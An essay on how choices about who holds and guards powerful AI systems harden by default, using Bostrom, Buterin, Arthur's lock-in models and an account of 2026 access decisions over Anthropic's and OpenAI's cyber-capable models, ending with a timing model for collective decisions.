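# Mechanisms for Making AI Security Choices by Collective Decision Instead of by Default

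## What it means for an AI security choice to be made by default

An AI security choice is a choice about who holds powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, who may use them, and who protects society against their misuse or failure. A company makes one when it decides whether to sell a model that can find and exploit software flaws to anyone or limit it to a small group. Anthropic chose to limit access in 2026, when it restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos. A government makes one when it decides whether hospitals and power companies should run their own AI defenses or depend on a national agency with better ones. A developer makes one when it decides whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who downloads them can run the model and nobody can recall the copies.

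Often nobody treats these matters as decisions about security. A company picks its first customers for commercial reasons, a ministry signs a contract because it needs a tool by spring, and an official issues an emergency order after an incident. Together, these actions may determine whether a few actors or many will guard everyone else, even though nobody was asked to decide that. An arrangement that results from separate actions in this way is a de facto choice, or a default.

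### Few guardians or many

Under centralized security, one actor or a small coalition holds the strongest systems and polices dangerous uses. Under pluralistic security, many independent actors hold capable systems and defend themselves and one another. Real arrangements fall between the two. Which approach looks safer depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it.

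The term "offense-defense balance" comes from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, defines it as the comparative investment that each side needs in order to win. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates it with invented countries. In one case, an invader must spend three times as much to seize half of a mountainous neighbor as the neighbor must spend to hold it, a ratio of 3:1 that favors defense. If the invader wants the whole country, the defender has to spread a small population thin, and the ratio drops to 1:1. Against a third country with a long, exposed coast, it might be 1:2, which favors attack. The balance therefore changes with the target, the aim and the pair of opponents, even when technology is fixed.

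Pluralistic security has a good chance of working when defense is easy, because many actors can each protect themselves. But if attacks are easy, one malicious or careless holder among thousands can hurt everyone, which strengthens the case for having few holders.

Nobody yet knows which of these conditions mature AI will bring. Attackers and defenders can use the same tool to find a hole in a program, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the question of how to steer the balance toward safety as open. In biology, according to one study the report cites, attackers already have the edge and AI may widen it. In cybersecurity, the researcher Andrew Lohn expects AI to produce more, and more complex, software for defenders to cover, but also to help them write software with fewer flaws. Another forum analysis, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, argues that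 even with better tools, defenders' AI would have to obey the law while attackers' AI would not, but it too reaches no firm conclusion. All of this evidence concerns present tools or guesses about future ones, while the arrangement that countries and companies are now building may have to last into a period when the tools are very different. Anyone choosing between centralized and pluralistic security today must do so without knowing whether mature AI will favor attackers or defenders, which is the fact that matters most to the choice.

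### Bostrom's urn and Buterin's air filters

The best-known argument for centralization comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other people would rediscover the method, and confiscation would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Deterrence would not stop the few people who would destroy a city even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over eight thousand people in a world of eight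 billion.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Because motives are hard to change, two remedies remain: policing that can intercept nearly any preparation for mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states. As an extreme example of the first, Bostrom describes everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors in real time. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could provide the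 second.

Bostrom does not conclude that the world should build any of this. He warns that despots could use the surveillance and that a world government in the wrong hands might never permit an alternative, and he says he has not weighed these dangers against the benefits. The step in his argument most relevant to timing is that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. A society that waits for the warning may find that it can no longer choose.

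In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, cites Bostrom's neck tag as an example of what he wants to avoid. He argues that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and offers the Covid pandemic as evidence. Research funded by several major governments may have started it (the origin remains in dispute), and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. His alternative is "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves and preferring those that work without a trusted authority. His examples are air filtration, early detection of disease in wastewater, vaccines with open-source instructions, and software that is hard to break. He also thinks that free societies depend on defense being easy.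 Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that defenses of this kind take too long. If very capable AI is three years away, there is no time to rebuild the world's ventilation and software first. He answers partly with legal liability. If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would also want the ability to cut the world's available compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, although this is quite a centralized measure for someone who favors decentralization. Bostrom would also promote air filters and outbreak monitoring, but he thinks such protections cover only special subsets of the dangers. They disagree about what to do when partial protections run out, because Buterin thinks centralized control would recreate the danger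 it was meant to prevent. Their disagreement turns on whether some possible technology could defeat every dispersed defense, and neither claims to know.

Spreading a defensive tool is not always safe either. In the essay with the invented countries, one country builds impenetrable walls against an invader. The walls also happen to protect a third country from the blowback of its own biological weapons, which gives that country less reason to refrain from using them.

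### How a default hardens

A choice made in ignorance would matter less if people could easily revise it. Hardening is the process by which a default becomes too difficult or too well defended to change, and economists have a model for its early stages. W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, all drivers use it. Nobody can predict which side that will be, and it may not be the better one.

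His formal version has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of adopter, one with a natural preference for A and the other for B. They arrive in random order. Each picks whatever pays best at that moment and keeps it. Both technologies have increasing returns: the more people have adopted one, the more it is worth to the next. Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives numbers adapted from a later paper of Arthur's:

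| Earlier adopters of the option | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it is the newcomer's natural preference | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Payoff if it is not | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Suppose hospitals, banks and ministries each choose between A, relying on the guarded systems of the frontrunner (the company or country with the most capable AI), and B, running their own. At first each follows its own preference, and A's lead over B rises and falls like a running tally of coin tosses. Once 80 have adopted A and 59 have adopted B, a newcomer who prefers B gets a payoff of 15.9 from B but 16 from A, so it chooses A. Every later adopter does the same, so A's lead keeps growing. If B were ahead by 21 instead, every later adopter would choose B.

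At first, A and B are equally likely to win. If early adopters give A a lead of ten, its chance of winning rises to about 74 percent. The cost of changing the outcome rises even faster, and Arthur writes that with increasing returns "timing becomes all-important." Someone who wanted B to win could pay each adopter who prefers A just enough to switch, starting with the first. After 21 adoptions B would win without further payments, at an average total cost of about 10.5 units. Someone who waits until A has won and a hundred more people have adopted it must pay 10.1 units to bring over a single newcomer, even one who prefers B. By then, small subsidies no longer affect the outcome.

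In this version neither technology is better for everyone, but in another of Arthur's, one is. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each newcomer sensibly chooses A, and after ninety adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 with the same number.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real people look ahead. An owner of B who could foresee the 31 would sell below cost early on and recover the money later. This is a fair objection, because Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns or promotes the technologies, which is false of AI. AI companies compete hard for early customers, so strategy will probably decide more than luck. But foresight helps only those who know the later payoffs. The economic historian Paul David, who developed the idea of path dependence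 (that outcomes depend on the route taken to them) alongside Arthur, pointed out that lock-in can happen before anyone knows those payoffs. AI security looks like such a case, because the offense-defense balance is unknown.

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, extends the argument to institutions, where he expects the effects to be stronger. The four sources of increasing returns he takes from Arthur could all arise in an agency that builds its defenses around a frontrunner's model. The agency pays large set-up costs, its staff learn the system, its partners connect to it, and others adopt it because they expect it to prevail.

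Investment then makes the parts depend on each other. The standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches goes back to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, though most engineers came to prefer a broader one. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement had to fit what was still in use, so the gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment. People usually call such investments sunk costs, which economists advise ignoring. Pierson dislikes the term here because old investments that still yield benefits are a good reason to keep an existing standard.

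Precedent also helps set defaults. George Stephenson reused the gauge he had used at the mines rather than working out the best one for modern railways. Pierson argues that people in politics also tend to repeat earlier choices, because they fit new information into their existing views, mistakes are hard to trace to a cause, and the rules of most institutions favor the status quo. An emergency arrangement can become normal in this way, so that every alternative looks like a risky change.

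In the last stage, those outside lose bargaining power. Actors who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their favor, so a small initial gap in power widens until the weaker side stops asking because it expects to be refused. There are also fewer deals that would benefit both sides. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares certain agreements to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes. Suppose two countries might each still be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. Both could gain from promising that the winner will share, but once one has won, it has no reason to sign.

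William MacAskill takes this argument furthest in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for events that could easily have gone otherwise and whose effects would last for much of civilization's future. In one mechanism, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity," a government that can secure its power for ten years uses that time to secure it for twenty more, then forty. He is not confident that any of this will happen, only that it is likely enough to matter. He also raises a problem for Buterin's position. If defense becomes overwhelmingly strong, nobody can dislodge anyone else, and the distribution of resources at that moment may persist indefinitely. Pluralistic security could then preserve an unequal starting position as firmly as a world government could.

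### The parts of a decision point

The alternative to a default is a decision point: a moment at which a body with standing chooses between real alternatives while each is still feasible. It has five parts:

- information about what the systems can do and who holds them;
- a trigger, meaning a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to act or decide;
- time between the trigger and the moment when one of the options disappears;
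- a forum with standing, so that the people it binds accept that it may decide for them;
- power to make the result bind those who would rather ignore it.

An emergency order has the power to act but usually lacks the time to compare alternatives. A public hearing may have good information and no power. Bostrom's account of the early history of the atomic bomb shows how much one missing part can matter. Many scientists joined the American bomb project for fear that Nazi Germany would get there first. They kept working after Germany's defeat, which might have prompted them to reconsider if anyone had agreed beforehand that it should. After the war, many of them wanted international control of atomic energy. They understood the weapon better than anybody, but they no longer had control over nuclear policy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and at the peak of the Cold War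 the two sides had about 70,000 warheads between them.

A forum on AI security may need to see capabilities that are dangerous to describe in public. Bostrom describes a similar problem in his thought experiment about an easily made bomb, where the discoverer can persuade other physicists to stay silent only by telling them why, and each explanation spreads the secret.

### Whether a deliberate choice would be better

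The most obvious reason to decide deliberately is legitimacy. These arrangements put everyone either at risk or under someone's protection, and people have some claim to a say in which. Arthur's model gives another reason. If the outcome is easy to steer early and nearly impossible to steer late, then leaving things alone also determines it, based on whatever reasons the first few adopters had.

Many people think uncertainty is a reason to put off large commitments until more is known. This view can be partly reconciled with deciding early, since a forum can decide to keep both centralized and pluralistic security feasible for a while and use the time to learn how the offense-defense balance is changing. But keeping both feasible is difficult. Arthur warns that when a government tries to keep two increasing-returns technologies in balance, a small subsidy does nothing for the laggard and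 a large one drives out the leader. Waiting also has a drawback, because agreements that work as insurance can be made only while the outcome is unknown.

Collective decisions also carry a risk of capture. The companies and governments with the most at stake have most of the information, and a single forum gives them a single place to apply pressure. Even an honest forum can make mistakes, and those mistakes affect everyone. Buterin gives two examples. The first is the World Health Organization's long silence about airborne spread. The second is SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million. Pierson's work raises a similar concern. Competition and learning correct mistakes in markets, though imperfectly, and do so much less in politics,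 so a collective decision may become difficult to change sooner than the default it replaced.

Dispersed trial and correction also has a mixed record. The railways never moved to the gauge that most engineers wanted. But the most famous supposed failure, the QWERTY keyboard, may have done very little harm. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put the advantage of its rival, the Dvorak layout, at 2 to 6 percent at most. People could live with the errors in keyboards and railways, or fix them piecemeal. Whether they could do the same with AI depends on whether the first serious failure under pluralistic security leaves enough intact to learn from, and on whether a failed central guardian would let anyone try something else.

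## How access to the most capable models was decided in 2026

Between February and October 2026, two American companies and the US government decided who could use the most capable AI models. They did this through product launches, an executive order, a letter from the Commerce Department and several private requests. No legislature voted on any of these steps, and some took effect on the day the public first heard of them.

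### Two companies choose the defenders

On April 7, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not put the model on general sale. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected such capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix what flaws they could first.

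Anthropic could restrict access because it owned the model. It had been talking to US officials, and many of the partners had already used Mythos for several weeks, but nobody outside the company had a vote in the decision. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from later that month, points out that no regulator could have required the restriction, and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos without it. By then, unauthorized users had reportedly gained access despite the restriction.

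OpenAI had taken a different approach two months earlier. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot in which people doing security work could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised to use objective criteria instead of manual decisions.

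OpenAI's approach was closer to pluralistic security than a list of chosen partners is, but not by as much as the company's language suggests. OpenAI wrote the access criteria, and the most permissive model still went first to a limited set of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the company demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington and briefed the Five Eyes allies (the intelligence partnership of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

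### Europe waits for an invitation

The European Union was not on the list for access to Mythos. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after they learned that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, The Next Web reported. No European institution could see the findings. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. George Osborne, an OpenAI executive and former British finance minister, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to OpenAI's own new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

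Commission officials then traveled to San Francisco to negotiate, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* recounts, and at the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. The two sides negotiated the scope of that access for months, and American export controls interrupted the talks. ENISA began testing around September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that the agency received Mythos 5 when version 5.1 already existed, and for defensive use only. The EU's AI Act included binding rules on general-purpose models, but the powers to enforce them did not start until August, so in the spring the Commission had to bargain like any other applicant.

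On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the expansion followed several weeks of work with those partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would eventually need tools this strong, which is far more than a company can admit by hand in batches of 150.

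### A voluntary order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for an almost identical order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The main change was to reduce the government's maximum period of early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the final text also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to consult. The importance of this addition became apparent ten days later.

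The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may ask whether a model is covered, let the government use it for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners," and work with the government to choose those partners. The public can wait longer than 30 days. These steps are all optional for the developer, and one clause disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

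That clause may have been legally necessary. Just Security argued in a separate analysis that the president could not have imposed a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the government benchmark as the scaffolding a mandatory system would need. The benchmark is also the closest thing to a trigger in the sequence, but it falls short because the test is classified and a high score doesn't oblige anyone to act.

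The White House consulted agencies and at least some of the companies. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks while the approach was being developed.

### A compulsory letter

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect risky requests) that could redirect a question to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*. Users were told about the switch except when the system detected signs that someone might be using Fable's answers to train a rival model. AI researchers were furious about this exception. Anthropic apologized, and on June 11 it made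 the switch visible in those cases too.

The next day, a Friday, Anthropic received a directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order and called it unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

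The legal basis was export control law, which Congress and the Commerce Department had designed to control sensitive goods and know-how crossing borders. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools, so a chatbot's answers could arguably count as exports. It is much less clear that concern about some answers justifies barring every foreigner from the whole model.

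According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no specific reasons in the letter and had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, and found that several weaker models could do what the report described. Anthropic had a large financial stake in that finding, but it named the models it had tested, including a Chinese one, so the claim is easy to check.

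Other explanations circulated, including a claim recorded by the Council on Foreign Relations that the real cause was Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. When a government does not publish its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted because of a danger or a grievance, and other developers do not know what to avoid.

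On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

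Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company promised to give government testers expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside them. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and give the government computing power for research. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts more harmless coding work. Some of these promises continued things Anthropic already did. However, early government access had only been an offer to developers on June 2, and by June 30 it was part of how Anthropic got its product back.

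Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If such a scale had existed in early June, with an agreed score at which the government would step in, it could have settled the argument over the Amazon report.

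### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

An older dispute made the government's motives harder to judge. Since February, the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic over the terms for military use of Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In early June, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the designation, according to Fortune (2026).

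Glasswing and the export controls concerned who may use a model. The Pentagon dispute is about whether the developer, through its contract, or a state customer sets the limits on how the model is used. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning gives other developers a strong incentive not to insist on limits.

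A contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June ban was a continuation of the same dispute. The suspicion is plausible but unproven, and the two actions came from different departments under different laws.

### GPT-5.6 and the licensing argument

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, but this time officials cited no law. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, described the partners as vetted by the federal government and quoted OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default." The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

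Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had made the full case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that the administration, like a licensing authority, now decides what standard a frontier model must meet, who may have it early and when it may go on sale. In his view, a combination of steps created this system. The order created the procedure, the export controls showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government, and OpenAI's compliance showed that the lesson had been learned.

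Conner works for a progressive think tank that opposes Trump on most things, but people on the right interpret events the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is a post by a writer who predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would become an involuntary preapproval regime. On June 26 he said he had been right.

The argument is weakest on OpenAI's motive for accepting a two-week delay. The company might have agreed without any threat, because it had been briefing the government on its cyber models since April and had its own reasons to go slowly. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "Bad news," and few companies would have refused a request from a government that had just taken a rival's best product off the market. "Licensing in practice" is a fair description, though in some ways too generous. An ordinary licence comes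 with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, while the administration has declined to publish the framework it uses here. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He has no evidence that anyone has tried this, but he objects that outsiders would not know if they did.

He also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic, Conner and the Just Security essay all support letting a government hold back a model under a statute, so the disagreement is not really over whether it should ever have that power.

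The same discretion soon affected America's allies. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model for the first time. Later that month, the White House wanted American reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies," according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By October 11, the White House had reversed its block on British testing, according to press reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Two days later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with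 foreign governments.

### Law, resilience or self-regulation

Critics of this approach disagree about what should replace it. The April essay in Just Security argues for relying on law instead of companies' goodwill. It credits Anthropic with behaving well but warns that the next company might sell a similar model to anyone or publish its weights. The essay proposes that regulators test a model before broad release and hold it back if it crosses a harm threshold fixed in advance. California's existing reporting law provides a possible threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

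The proposal would have supplied the standard that was missing on June 12. It would have done less about April, because the regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, and Anthropic never wanted that for Mythos Preview. Anthropic would still have chosen its own partners, and that choice shut Europe out.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access does more harm than good in the long run, because it concentrates power in a few companies and agencies while the underlying software stays weak. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If that is right, restrictions delay wider access to similar capabilities by less than a year. The essay recommends focusing instead on faster patching and sturdier infrastructure,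 and notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also warns that countries that have seen Washington switch off an American model overnight may turn to Chinese ones.

The essay's strongest point is about what restriction leaves undone. Glasswing's results support it, since Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking and patching flaws rather than finding them. But six to nine months is a useful head start for someone with 10,000 serious flaws to fix, and the essay allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for a first model of this kind. It objects to the restriction becoming permanent.

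A third proposal, Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, would take Glasswing out of Anthropic's control and make it an independent self-regulator for the whole industry. Its author, a governance adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, models the new body on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident because a meltdown at one plant would have hurt them all. He thinks such bodies need independent expert assessors, serious consequences for companies that stay out, participation across the industry, and an outside authority to enforce their judgments. He suggests the Federal Trade Commission for the last role, which would require no new law because the commission can already pursue companies for deception if they publicly adopt a code and then break it.

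He acknowledges that a badly designed version could become a cartel in which newcomers have to ask established companies for permission to compete. Another difficulty is that the deception rule binds only those who have signed up, and it punishes them after the fact, which is late if the breach is the release of a dangerous model. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might be the ideal place for the work in the medium term. In October, it instead moved the Glasswing partners into its own verification program.

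### Which restrictions lasted

| Restriction | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | What outlived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos for chosen partners only | Anthropic | April to October | Tiers of access that security teams apply for |
| No access for ENISA | Anthropic, then US export controls | April to about September | Access one version behind |
| Ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 19 days | Anthropic's commitments on early testing |
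| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | About two weeks | Government clearance before a broad launch |
| Block on British testing | White House | Reversed by October 11 | Doubt about what developers may share abroad |

Nearly every individual restriction was gone within months, but the procedures behind them stayed. Anthropic and OpenAI began the spring with opposed philosophies and ended up with similar systems. Anthropic's program now has three tiers, and applicants have to show that they qualify. OpenAI's program, renamed Daybreak, requires identification and a professional use. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that security vendors could build the restricted service into products for their own customers. Those vendors now have a business that depends on the tiers, and Pierson expects that kind of investment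 to make an arrangement last.

The government's role is less entrenched than the companies' tiers because its framework has no statute behind it. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, and a successor could revoke this framework the same way, which would leave the companies' tiers in place. Still, Tech Policy Press warned that a process that depends on White House discretion could become the permanent structure of frontier AI governance without input from developers, researchers or the public, and clearing a second or third model in the same way would make that more likely.

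## How much time a collective decision has

The Commerce Department closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign users in one evening, while ENISA took months to negotiate its access. A legislature, a treaty conference or a citizens' assembly might not be able to settle such questions before separate actions like these do.

### The timing test

A mechanism acts in time if:

*detection + convening + deliberation + binding < hardening + pause*

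Each word stands for a length of time. Detection runs from when an issue arises (say, a company finishes training a model that can break into most banks) until someone able to start the process knows about it. Convening is the time it takes to assemble a body with standing. Deliberation covers hearing evidence, comparing the alternatives and settling on one. Binding is the time before the result constrains people who would rather ignore it, which may include ratification, lawsuits and hiring inspectors. The first term on the other side is the time the default takes to harden, counted from the same starting point. The last term is the time added by a pause, which is a temporary stop to some or all frontier AI development.

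Because a default hardens gradually, somebody has to choose the deadline for changing it. In Arthur's model the deadline was clear, because once one technology led by 21 adopters, every newcomer joined it. Real cases rarely have such a clear threshold, and a company that profits from the default has a reason to insist that the deadline passed long ago.

Suppose hospitals and power companies have started to rely on one frontrunner's guarded models for their defense, and a legislature wants to choose between keeping this arrangement and having them run their own models. All the numbers are assumed. Detection takes 3 months, convening 4, deliberation 6 and binding 11, or 24 in total. The default becomes hard to reverse after 15 months, when most of the hospitals have signed long contracts and let their own security staff go. The table changes one assumption at a time.

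| Change to the assumptions | Total lag (months) | Time available (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 15 | 9 months late |
| Detection is immediate | 21 | 15 | 6 months late |
| Convening is immediate | 20 | 15 | 5 months late |
| Deliberation is immediate | 18 | 15 | 3 months late |
| Binding takes 1 month | 14 | 15 | 1 month to spare |
| The default hardens in 9 months | 24 | 9 | 15 months late |
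| The default hardens in 25 months | 24 | 25 | 1 month to spare |
| A pause adds 12 months | 24 | 27 | 3 months to spare |

Here, the decision would take effect too late even with no deliberation at all. It would take effect in time if a regulator already had the power to carry out the result when the process started, and deliberation could be just as careful. Contracts that let hospitals leave cheaply would also work if they delayed hardening by ten months. With other numbers, a different lag would matter most.

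Adding up the lags can overstate the total, since officials can draft a law while a forum is still hearing evidence. Nobody knows the hardening time exactly, but shortening a lag still improves the chance of finishing in time. If we also assume that the hardening time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 and 30 months, the 24-month process has a 25 percent chance of finishing in time and the 14-month process has a 67 percent chance.

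### Why a pause must be agreed beforehand

The last row of the table assumes that the pause starts before the default hardens, but deciding on a pause also takes time. Legislators starting from nothing might take 3 months to detect the problem, 4 to convene, 2 to agree on a pause and 7 to make it binding (these figures are also assumed). That comes to 16 months, and the default hardened at 15, so the pause would protect the arrangement that the legislators wanted to keep open to change.

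A pause might begin one month after detection, with 11 of the original 15 months left, if companies and governments have already settled what triggers it, who declares it and who checks compliance. Agreement is also easier to reach beforehand, as with insurance, because no company knows yet whether it will be the one ahead.

A pause also has to slow the hardening of the default. If developers stop training new models but hospitals keep signing contracts for the old ones, the default keeps hardening. A 12-month pause that halves the speed of hardening adds 6 months, and the decision in the example is 3 months late again. Milder measures may add less. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models a 60-to-90-day waiting period as delaying the full automation of AI research by about two months.

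### The Collingridge dilemma

Deciding everything as early as possible doesn't work, because people don't yet know what harm a technology will do when it is still easy to change. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

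Leaded gasoline is a good example. After workers died making the lead additive in 1924, its American producer suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. The product had been on sale for only about two years, so there was very little to undo. But the committee the Surgeon General appointed had only a few months, and slow lead poisoning takes far longer to show up. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban and urged further study in case wider use changed that conclusion, and sales resumed. By the time American regulators started to phase out lead in the 1970s, refiners and carmakers had spent decades designing fuel and engines that depended on it, and the United States didn't finish removing it from ordinary road fuel until 1996.

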